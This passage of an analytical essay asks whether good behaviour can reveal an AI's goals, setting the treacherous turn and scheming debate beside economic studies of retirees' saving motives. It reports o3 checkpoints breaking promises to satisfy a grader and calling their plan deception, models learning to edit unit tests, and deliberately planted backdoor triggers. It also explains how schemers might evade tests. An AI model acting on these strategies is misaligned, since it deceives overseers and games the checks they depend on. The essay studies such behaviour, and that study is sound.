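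The chain store and its competitors also know how many towns there are. For an AI, the equivalent of the last town is the point at which it no longer needs people's trust, and perhaps neither side knows when that will be. If people don't know the date, a guarantee that imitation will last until seven stages before it gives them very little warning.

### Can people still learn from good behavior?

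The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), argues that the treacherous turn argument may prove too much. Critics of Bostrom had suggested testing an AI many times in a sealed environment and releasing it if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that an AI with bad intentions would also behave well during the tests. Danaher compares this reply to sceptical theism. When others cite pointless suffering as evidence against God, sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to know whether any suffering is pointless. Bostrom and the sceptical theists both reject an inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a mind far superior to ours.

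This reply can have troubling consequences. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods may have no way to know whether helping would prevent some greater good. Danaher argues that if an AI can also hide how clever it is, people would have to suspect the systems they already use. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for example, might be biding its time. He sees two options. People can treat the conclusion as absurd and give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, or they can accept it, in which case they should be even more worried than Bostrom and stop developing AI. Danaher doesn't choose between them.

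The case for giving up the idea relies partly on a comparison with the philosopher David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. People sensibly ignore this doubt in daily life. But a misaligned AI, unlike the sun, might have something to gain by misleading people.

Some testing is still useful despite the treacherous turn. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned AI that isn't strategic and misbehaves on 1 percent of tasks at random. If people start with even odds that their AI is of this kind, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds to less than 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead they see a 50 percent chance that the AI is aligned, a 49 percent chance that it is misaligned in this non-strategic way, and a 1 percent chance that it is a skilled impostor that passes every test. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that it is aligned rises to 98 percent.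 Almost all the remaining 2 percent is the chance that it is an impostor, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

The turnpike reading strengthens Bostrom's position against Danaher in one respect. It explains why good behavior might be uninformative without assuming that the AI can outwit its examiners, since the pension manager needs no special cunning to invest well. It also makes the doubt much narrower than the sceptical theist's. The doubt applies to steps that aligned and misaligned agents would both take for their own reasons, and people can still learn from side decisions, changed horizons and an agent's spending. It therefore doesn't imply general paralysis or an end to AI research.

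A related complaint is that no observation could count against the treacherous turn. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics of their work. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be acting out of generosity or plotting to poison everyone. Nobody takes the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot, and they think people should judge friendly AI systems the same way.

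The cookies are no evidence against a poisoner, since a poisoner would also bring them. People dismiss the idea because they know from experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to do without people's trust. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a bad goal is in the first place, and good behavior on a shared path cannot settle that. One reader commented on the essay that someone who can describe a workable deceptive strategy today has reason to worry that a more capable system will find it, even if no current system could carry it out.

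The charge is fair when people use the treacherous turn to explain away every observation. The turnpike reading is easier to test. The model would be wrong about agents with different goals, long horizons and exchangeable resources if they behaved differently from the start, or if they still behaved alike after someone shortened their horizons. Imitation can also be tested, because an imitating agent should change its behavior when it believes nobody is watching. Researchers have tried to produce such changes in the laboratory.

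Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that people will get only one chance to make AI safe. They point out that there are many degrees of power between helplessness and world domination, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle, and that engineers can find and fix problems along the way. This argument is stronger for agents that have to imitate the aligned agent than for agents that share its path. The bookkeeper turns when it still has nearly an even chance of failing, and agents that lose more by imitating turn earlier still, so people would probably see some failed attempts. Agents that share the path lose nothing by waiting, and engineers may find no problem to fix in the years before they turn.

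### Would a misaligned AI give itself away early?

According to the LessWrong article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that learning human values would be much easier for a system with limited resources than learning to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. On this view, an AI that lacks human values will probably fail clumsily while it is still weak, and people will notice. Some call this outcome a "sordid stumble", in contrast to a treacherous turn.

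The article suggests that an AI might become a competent liar before it acquires the right values, partly because good values may be harder to train than general ability. Many different tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but few reward it for having exactly the goals that people have.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested how well a current language model manages its reputation. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. It had access to its true chance of success and had to report whether its confidence was high or low. If it reported high confidence and then failed, it could lose the user's trust later. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. When the researchers made the immediate fee matter more, it bluffed more, as theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But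 it did the same when its reputation was secure, and it bluffed too little when the best strategy was always to bluff. It seems to have understood the basic trade-off but misjudged how much trust it had, an error that could expose an impostor.

Goertzel's objection has little force when agents share a path. The pension manager doesn't have to maintain any lies while it invests, so it can be bad at lying and still keep its goal hidden. Clumsy investments would reveal a lack of skill but not what it wanted the money for. The objection is much stronger in the bookkeeper's case, because the bookkeeper has to keep judging what an aligned agent would do and get it right every time.

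### What training would have to produce

Pretending is worthwhile only for an AI that cares enough about the distant future. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of reward at every step for 1,000 steps by pretending, then gets a prize. With a discount factor of 0.999, the prize has to be worth about 1,700 units to make up for the lost reward and the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to be worth about 2.3 million. An AI in training can expect a great deal more training and oversight, so it would have to care about outcomes very far in the future.

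It isn't obvious how training would produce such goals. The usual method, gradient descent, changes a model's parameters in small steps that improve its performance on the current examples. If a model cares only about the near future, making it look slightly further ahead would distract it from its task without making pretense worthwhile, so training should discourage that change. A model might also learn what its trainers want before it acquires any long-term goal. Training could then direct it toward what they want, leaving no separate goal to hide.

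Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, analyzes the opposite worry in detail. He calls a model a schemer if it tries to score well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. A schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode (the span of time over which training pushes the model to do well), and believe that scoring well now will help it gain power.

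Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to do well, since power is useful for nearly all of them. The other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. Training might therefore arrive at a schemer's goal by chance and then reinforce it, or it might turn a model into a schemer because that is an easy way to improve its score. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human, if developers train it by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

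Carlsmith takes several of the objections seriously. Before a model understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it lowers the model's reward in the current episode, and developers could strengthen this effect with tests designed for the purpose. He also doubts that small changes to a model could easily turn a non-schemer into a schemer. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may lower its score, and scheming may not bring it enough power soon enough to be worthwhile. But he expects developers to have reasons to train models for long-term goals on purpose, because many valuable tasks take a long time.

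The turnpike reading weakens the objection about long-term goals but doesn't remove it, because a hidden goal must still extend beyond the test. But the figures of 1,700 and 2.3 million assume that the AI gives something up with each step of good behavior. On a shared path it gives up nothing, so even a prize that carries almost no weight can keep the agent there. Training can't penalize the agent for a lower score either, because the agent does exactly what an aligned one would do.

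Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Katja Grace, argues that once a model is scheming, its final goal no longer affects how it behaves in training. Training therefore does nothing to hold that goal in place, and it might drift. A model that schemes to protect its present goal may fail even if nobody catches it. The same problem applies to agents that share a path honestly. A training process that responds only to behavior can't tell apart the reward functions within one of Skalse and Abate's indistinguishable classes any better than a human observer can. A developer who trained an aligned pension manager only on investment would have no assurance that it stayed aligned.

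## Human savers: the same problem in economic data

Households are the best-studied real agents that save in similar ways for different reasons. Economists have argued about those reasons since at least the 1960s, and have focused mostly on two. People may save to leave money to heirs (the bequest motive) or to be able to pay if something goes wrong, such as a long illness or years in a nursing home (the precautionary motive).

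Suppose two widows each have $300,000 and a pension that covers their daily expenses. One wants to leave the money to her daughter. The other wants to be sure she can afford four years in a good nursing home at $75,000 a year. Neither touches the money, so their bank statements could match for decades. What they leave when they die may not distinguish them either. If both die suddenly, each leaves $300,000. If both need four years of care, each may end up with nothing, because Medicaid, the US public program that pays for care when people can't, requires single people to use up nearly all their own money first. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, point out that large bequests and large care bills can both be accidental.

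A random end could reveal the goal of the agent that wanted to finish in the red room, because that agent had to go there early in case time ran out. The first widow doesn't know when she will die, but this doesn't reveal her goal. To be ready at any time, she only needs to have money, and so does the widow who fears needing care.

### One dollar, two purposes

In 1981, the economists Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers estimated that a large part of American wealth came from transfers between generations. Franco Modigliani disagreed and argued that people had mostly saved it for their own later lives. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002) argued in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation* that nobody can divide wealth between the two motives in advance, because the same dollar serves both. It pays for care if the saver needs it, and otherwise it goes to the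 heirs. They compared wealth to traveler's checks, which people take on vacation just in case and usually bring home uncashed.

An example with invented numbers shows how different motives can lead to the same saving. Suppose a retiree has a 30 percent chance of needing care, and her heirs get whatever she doesn't spend on it. If she values a dollar spent on care at 4 and a dollar left to her heirs at 0, a saved dollar is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her. If she values them at 0.5 and 1.5, it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5, which is also 1.2. In both cases, she should save a dollar whenever spending it now is worth less than 1.2, so her saving only partly reveals her goal.

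The overlap also means that a second motive may add little to a person's savings. A retiree might keep $200,000 in case she needs care and want to leave her heirs $150,000 if she doesn't. The $200,000 covers both, and she would keep all of it even if she stopped caring about her heirs.

Dynan and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of a household that lives through two thirty-year periods. When the only uncertainty was how long people would live, the young saved 10 percent of their income. Adding uncertain earnings and medical bills raised this to 14.0 percent. Then adding a bequest motive, which the economists made as strong as they thought plausible, raised it only to 15.2 percent. This last increase was probably small partly because the bequest motive was added second. When two motives overlap, the one added second tends to look unimportant.

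For the same reason, a change in circumstances can fail to reveal a motive. Dynan and colleagues expected that if a tax took away people's estates, saving would change only modestly for all but the very wealthy. An observer might then wrongly conclude that people had never cared about leaving money to their heirs, when they also had another reason to save.

In a 1998 survey of American households, close to half said that leaving an inheritance was important or very important to them, but only 8 percent mentioned their estate or their children when they listed their reasons for saving. Dynan and colleagues consider these answers consistent. A household may well want to leave money and still name illness as its reason for saving, because it would save nearly as much if it had no heirs.

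### What happens to the money late in life

*Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021) uses interviews conducted every two years with Americans aged 70 or older. It compares couples in which one spouse died with similar couples in which both survived. On average, a death reduced a couple's wealth by an extra $160,000. Medical and other end-of-life costs explained only about $22,000 of this. Another $87,000 went to heirs other than the surviving spouse, according to family members. These gifts are better evidence of a bequest motive than money left over when the last spouse dies, because the survivor could have used the money.

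Even wealth data from the end of life left savers' goals ambiguous until researchers looked at where the money went. De Nardi, French and Jones (2015), in *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement*, had also found that wealth drops sharply when a spouse dies, but attributed a large share of the drop to medical costs.

To estimate how strong the motives are, De Nardi and colleagues built a model of retired households and adjusted it until the simulated households resembled real ones in wealth and Medicaid use. The Medicaid data add information because retirees who are more averse to risk and retirees who have a worse safety net may save the same amount but end up on Medicaid at different rates. The fitted model also reproduced the $160,000 drop, which they had not used to fit it.

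They then removed the bequest motives, the medical costs or both, and calculated how retirees' wealth would change:

| Removed from the model | Poorer households (25th percentile) | Median household | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bequest motives | +7.5% | +7.4% | −14.8% |
| Medical costs | −60.0% | −21.1% | −3.1% |
| Both | −62.5% | −45.4% | −42.5% |

Removing both reduces average wealth by more than twice the sum of the separate effects. When only one is removed, the other still gives people a reason to keep much of their money. The increases in the first row occur because widows and widowers keep money that would otherwise have gone to other heirs.

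The table also shows why economists can disagree about which motive matters more. In the model, 53 percent of households save more for medical costs than for bequests. But richer households and couples, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests, so bequests have the larger effect on total savings. De Nardi and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

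### Parents and childless people

Economists can look for a bequest motive by comparing people who have children with people who don't. As Ameriks and colleagues recount, the economist Michael Hurd found in 1987 that otherwise similar retired households with and without children ran down their wealth at roughly the same pace. Many economists took this as evidence that bequest motives were weak.

The data used by De Nardi and colleagues show the same pattern. Between interviews, the wealth of households with children grew by about $1,900 less than that of childless households, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. But childlessness is a poor sign that someone has no bequest motive, because childless people leave money to others too. When the first spouse died, 40 percent of childless couples left something to heirs other than the survivor, compared with 30 percent of couples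 with children.

Estimates by Ameriks and colleagues suggest that childless people are more afraid than parents of having to rely on Medicaid, possibly because they have no children to help them. If so, the two groups may save at the same rate for different reasons, and comparing their saving rates would not separate the motives.

### Questions that force a choice

Ameriks and colleagues first worked out what they could learn from spending alone. In their model, a healthy 65-year-old woman with $80,000 in wealth and an income of $25,000 might spend only $12,000 a year because she strongly wants to leave a bequest, or because she strongly wants to avoid Medicaid. Spending is more informative for the rich. If a woman with $475,000 and an income of $50,000 spends only $30,000 a year, only a bequest motive can explain it, because she is in little danger of needing Medicaid.

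To separate the motives for everyone else, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues surveyed 938 older Americans online in 2006, most of them retired. The study's *Internet Appendix* (2010) reprints the questions. In one question, respondents imagined winning $100,000 that they had to divide at once between two locked boxes. Money in the first would go to their heirs when they died, and they could never spend it themselves. Money in the second could pay only for private long-term care.

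Ordinary savings are hard to interpret because the same money can pay for care or be left as a bequest, but the money in each box has only one use. The two retirees in the invented example above saved the same amount, but they would fill different boxes. The one who values only care would put everything in the care box, where a dollar is worth 1.2 to her. The other would put everything in the bequest box, where a dollar is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 0.15 in the care box.

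The other question asked respondents to imagine being 85, with $200,000, one year to live and a need for care throughout that year. They could accept care through Medicaid and leave all $200,000 to their heirs, or pay $50,000 for private care and leave $150,000. Eighty-three percent chose private care. The researchers then asked respondents for the most they would pay to avoid Medicaid. The median answer was $50,000 among those who had chosen private care and $10,000 among those who had chosen Medicaid.

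Parents' and childless people's spending looked very similar, but childless people put an average of 68.5 percent of the $100,000 in the care box, while parents put in an average of 51.5 percent.

Wealthier respondents tended to put slightly more in the bequest box, but they were also willing to give up slightly more of the $200,000 to avoid Medicaid. Their larger bequests did not necessarily mean that they worried less about care, because people who can already afford private care may leave a prize to their heirs even if they dread Medicaid. The researchers therefore needed more than one question, and had to take each person's wealth into account when they interpreted the answers.

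They did this by combining the survey answers with spending. Many combinations of bequest motive and fear of Medicaid fit a given level of spending, and the stronger one motive is, the weaker the other has to be. A given survey answer also fits many combinations, but in these a stronger bequest motive goes with a stronger fear of Medicaid, because the two have opposite effects on the answer. On a graph with one motive on each axis, the combinations that fit the spending form a falling line, and those that fit the answer form a rising one. The lines cross at the estimate for that person.

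In the 2007 version of the study, which Ameriks and colleagues published in 2011, this gave a single estimate for 238 of the 268 single people they analyzed. A bequest motive at or near zero could explain the spending of more than 90 percent of the 268. Once the researchers added the survey answers, very few people appeared to have no bequest motive. Fewer than half had a weak one, and more than a quarter had a strong one.

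The method worked only for people whose behavior roughly fit the model. The researchers left 230 of the survey's 498 single people out of the estimation. Of those left out, 104 spent more than the model could explain even if they had neither motive. The answers were also hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledged that the answers were doubtless subject to many biases.

### Do the estimates agree?

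Economists now mostly agree that both motives are real. French, Jones and McGee (2023), in *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?*, review the evidence and add a third, the wish to stay in one's own home. They conclude that all three are present but that researchers have not agreed on how much each matters. They also note that most attempts to tell the motives apart use more than data on wealth.

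Insurance is one such source of evidence. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests*, finds that models without a bequest motive can explain either why middle-class retirees rarely insure against care costs or why they spend their wealth slowly, but not both. People who save only in case they need care should find insurance attractive, while those who also want to leave money need it less, because their unspent savings go to their heirs. But Ameriks and colleagues list other reasons to avoid this insurance, including high prices, disputed claims and the risk that the insurer will no longer exist when the customer needs care. If people go without insurance because they think the policies are bad, their choice is weaker evidence of their motives for saving.

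De Nardi and colleagues report that the bequest motive they estimated for single people is about as strong as the one Lockwood estimated. The studies differ more on who has such a motive. De Nardi and colleagues find that bequests are a luxury, so people with little money do not intentionally leave them. Ameriks and colleagues find bequest motives well into the middle class, with no clear link to wealth. Part of this difference may arise because Ameriks and colleagues assumed that people begin to think about bequests once they can spend slightly more than they need to subsist, whereas De Nardi and colleagues estimated this threshold from the data.

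Despite these disagreements, economists have used late-life behavior and specially designed choices to narrow the range of possible motives further than they could from accumulation alone. To do so, they had to make assumptions about how people plan.

### How far the comparison goes

Savers do not know how long they will live, but their lifespans are limited. In the data used by De Nardi and colleagues, a single woman of 70 could expect to live about 14 more years, and a single man about 9. Their model assumes that nobody lives past 102. Economists can therefore observe many people's saving plans through to the end and use what they learn to interpret the saving of people who are still alive. Someone studying a new kind of agent may have no completed plans to learn from and may not know whether the agent's plan has an end.

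Economists also began with a short list of familiar motives. They already suspected that people wanted both to leave bequests and to have money for care, so they could write questions that asked people to trade one off against the other.

Most savers have no reason to hide their motives, either. A respondent lost nothing by putting the whole $100,000 in the care box, and the survey method relies on people answering honestly. When people can gain by hiding something, the authorities don't rely on their word. Older Americans can qualify for Medicaid sooner by giving their money to their children, so state programs check for transfers that applicants made over the previous three to five years.

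## Experiments on language models and trained agents

Savers' motives can stay hidden because the same money can serve several purposes. Two trained AI systems can also act alike because they learned from the same reward, even if neither is gathering resources or pretending. Most of the relevant experiments study either this effect of shared rewards or imitation. They use short tasks in which an agent has no resources to accumulate, so they test the turnpike reading only indirectly.

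### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level. In 2022, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Both goals lead to the same moves when the coin is at the right end, so the researchers could see the mistake only when they put the coin somewhere else.

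Agents on a turnpike diverge shortly before the horizon, but a coin-seeker and a right-runner make the same moves up to the last step of every training level. Watching the end more closely would not have distinguished them, so the observer needed a new setting, as with the miser and the saver at the bank. The agent behaved like a coin-seeker only because the training levels rewarded both goals equally. It was not imitating one, since it had nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

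Developers can deal with this by moving the coin around during training, so that running right earns less reward than finding the coin. This works against any rival goal that sometimes leads away from the reward, but not against the goal of getting the reward itself, because an agent with that goal goes wherever the coin is.

### Serving the developer or the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's output. For a coding task, the grader might run unit tests, which check whether the code does what it should. A model could write working code because its developers want working code, or because the grader rewards code that passes the tests. The two motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

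Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a notion of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower and means using a trick, such as editing the tests, to get a high score. A model can learn one such trick by habit without paying general attention to graders.

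Some models reason openly about graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't explain its final action. Højmark and colleagues therefore asked whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader would change its behavior.

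To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained copies of it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. These described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favors list comprehensions over for-loops. Both can build a list in Python and neither is more correct, but a list comprehension does it in one line where a for-loop takes several. The documents covered only what the grader rewards and never showed a model responding to it, because the trained copies might have imitated that response.

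The first version of the experiment failed. The researchers trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that favors list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote list comprehensions. An ordinary helpful model might likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. A shift toward the grader's preference would then not show whether the model was trying to serve the grader or the users.

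The researchers solved this by making two parties disagree. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. In those for the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them) − (rate when the users favor them).

Suppose a model has a general tendency to use list comprehensions and uses them 70 percent of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that follows the grader might use them 90 percent of the time in the first copy and 20 percent in the second, for a gap of 70 points. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of any general tendency to use comprehensions, including one that came from exposure to so much text about them.

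### What changed during training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. EU law was a control, since a fictional regulation should have little effect on how a model writes code. With six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

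On average, the gap between the grader and every other party grew in the grader's favor from the earliest to the latest checkpoint. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority. The grader's advantage grew clearly on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17 percent probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

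The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

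The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader would run the unit tests, called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

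The 9 percent result is as informative as the 87 percent result. In the documents for the 9 percent copy, the leadership wanted the task finished, so a model that served its developers would have broken the promise. The late checkpoint usually kept it, apparently because it thought a grader was rewarding honesty. An evaluator who saw only this copy would have called the model honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences.

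The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks scored only by unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The documents never mentioned editing tests, but both cheating models followed the grader's preferred coding style more than the original models did.

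| Model | Behavior measured | Gap in the grader's favor |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Broken promises | 16 points |
| o3, late checkpoint | Broken promises | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | List comprehensions | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, after learning to cheat | List comprehensions | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | List comprehensions | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, after learning to cheat | List comprehensions | 15 points |

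The figures for list comprehensions come from short Python problems and are averaged across the grader's three opponents. Redwood had already judged, from watching the training, that its version of gpt-oss-120b had internalized the lesson more than its version of Kimi had.

In these results, the models behave alike because they were trained on the same reward. A model trying to serve its developers and one trying to serve the grader would have earned the same score whenever the grader rewarded the intended behavior, so researchers could not tell from the score which one training was producing.

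### How far to trust the gap

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. A method that exaggerated the grader's influence would have given the same result, but a constant exaggeration could not explain why the gap grew from one o3 checkpoint to the next.

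The late checkpoint might have followed the grader more only because it remembered the documents better, and it did mention them more often. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only the runs in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference, but this check discards most of the evidence. On ten of the 14 sets of tasks, it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs. Longer reasoning was another possible cause, but the gap also grew when they compared runs of similar length.

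Chance differences between fine-tuned copies seem too small to matter. In a trial with a smaller model, the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times, and the final rates of list comprehensions all fell between 82 and 86 percent. This range probably understates the variation, because any two of the five copies shared more than 80 percent of their documents.

Other limits are more serious. The growth comes from a single training run, the tasks are short, and the public never used these checkpoints. OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so the 87 percent figure does not describe the released model. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they could not tell whether the model ignored its grader or had failed to recall the documents.

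### Why it doesn't work to tell the model

It would take much less work to write in the prompt that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other, then swap the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues tried this too. It worked on models they had instructed to please a particular party, and it showed that both the early and late o3 checkpoints favored the grader. But it could not reliably show which checkpoint favored the grader more. When the statement was in the user's part of the prompt, the gap between grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership was 50 for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one. When the statement was in the other parts of the prompt, where developers put their instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

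The likely reason is that a prompt describing a conflict between the grader and the users looks like a test. The reasoning of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, included the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap. Without any hint that the task had a hidden purpose, the model's two gaps were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor. After the researchers added a short tag labeling the task a "subtle bug", the gaps were 9 and 5 points against the grader.

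A model that recognizes a test can imitate the behavior it thinks the tester wants to see, whichever party it would follow elsewhere. Giving the model information through documents during training avoids putting clues to the test in the prompt. The researchers searched about 80,000 runs for signs that a model doubted the documents and found one. They could not detect unspoken doubt, though, and a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

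The case against prompts is partly circular. The researchers expected reward-seeking to increase with training, and they count the prompt method as a failure partly because it didn't show an increase. Someone who trusted prompts more than invented documents could draw the opposite conclusion. The reversal in gpt-5.5 is better evidence, since a stable preference should not flip when someone adds a single tag. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have reduced its gaps whatever its goal.

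### Approval as an end and as a means

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show why a model follows its grader. A terminal reward-seeker pursues approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one pursues it to serve another goal, perhaps because approval spares the model from modification or gives it more influence later. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish the two.

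The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values high scores in themselves from one that values them because high-scoring models get more responsibility. If both come to believe that the grader favors for-loops, both write for-loops, and their gaps are equal. The experiment changes which actions earn approval but leaves the consequences of approval the same. Similarly, if the bank moved its deposit counter to another window, the miser and the saver would both walk over to it, whereas a cut in the payout would affect only the saver.

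The equivalent of cutting the payout would be to convince a model that a high score will bring it nothing later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a roughly similar "honest test", in which developers give an AI real control over its own training inside a sealed system and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to use the model. A model that wants approval as a means to gain influence should refuse, because it would lose that influence.

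An aligned model would refuse too, so the test could expose a terminal reward-seeker, which is usually the less dangerous kind, but would leave an instrumental one looking aligned. The test also relies on trust, because a model might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behavior away. If they do so even once, later models have good reason to be suspicious.

Redwood Research adds an intermediate type, the influence-seeker, which wants developers to keep using it for its own sake and would give up reward now to remain in use. If developers noticed a reward-seeker and trained against its visible signs, they could end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer, both of which are harder to notice. Competition makes this more likely, because a developer in a race may have to either use a model with visible faults, train away the signs of those faults, or fall behind.

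Experiments with o3 show how hard it is to tell which type a real model is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test in which a hint in the prompt shows the model how to earn reward by going against its instructions. A late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and sometimes after learning that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it treated the threat of review as a bluff. It ignored the hint when the number was labeled "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it was not just copying any number in the prompt.

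One commenter on the post argued that only something close to a terminal reward-seeker would behave this way, since a schemer would not risk exposure for so small a gain. Another replied that the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers wanted it to use the hint. A schemer might also correctly judge that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over a minor offense, so it would risk little. The second commenter doubted that this o3 checkpoint could pursue a long-term hidden goal, but thought that nobody could yet classify it with confidence.

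How long the good behavior would last depends on why the model seeks reward. A terminal reward-seeker, which values reward for its own sake, keeps satisfying its grader for as long as it believes there is one. An instrumental reward-seeker, which uses reward as a means to another goal, imitates an aligned model until approval no longer helps it and then stops, which is the treacherous turn.

### Trying to grow a treacherous turn

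*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn on purpose by training small agents in a simple environment. It is the final report of TrojAI, a program on hidden behaviors that an attacker can plant in an AI model and set off with a trigger. The program was run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In the experiments, a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the researchers arranged the rewards so that a treacherous turn would earn more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning never produced one in the environments they tried.

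However, the researchers could easily train such behavior in directly. In another of the program's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid to a green square while avoiding squares of lava. In some training rounds, the researchers added a trigger to what the agent saw and rewarded it for stepping into the lava. The trained agent normally went to the green square, but walked into the lava whenever the trigger appeared. The team could create turn-like behavior by tampering with the training data in a similar way, or by having an agent copy examples of it.

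Small agents can therefore behave well under observation and badly afterwards, but training did not produce this pattern without help. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what an agent tries. An agent that loses reward whenever it misbehaves under observation may stop misbehaving before it discovers that doing so later would earn more reward. Reese and colleagues describe the attempt in two paragraphs without any figures, so it is weak evidence that such turns are rare. It is even weaker evidence for language models, which are trained on text about testing and shutdown and could infer that a turn would benefit them without having tried one.

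The experiment concerns imitation, since the rewards gave the agents a reason to behave differently once the observer could no longer stop them. It is less clear whether the planted behavior is also imitation. An agent that walks into lava when it sees a trigger may simply have learned two habits, with the trigger switching it from one to the other, and may not be hiding a goal.

### Evidence from inside the model

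If behavior leaves a goal ambiguous, an observer might look at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, a text map of a maze, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

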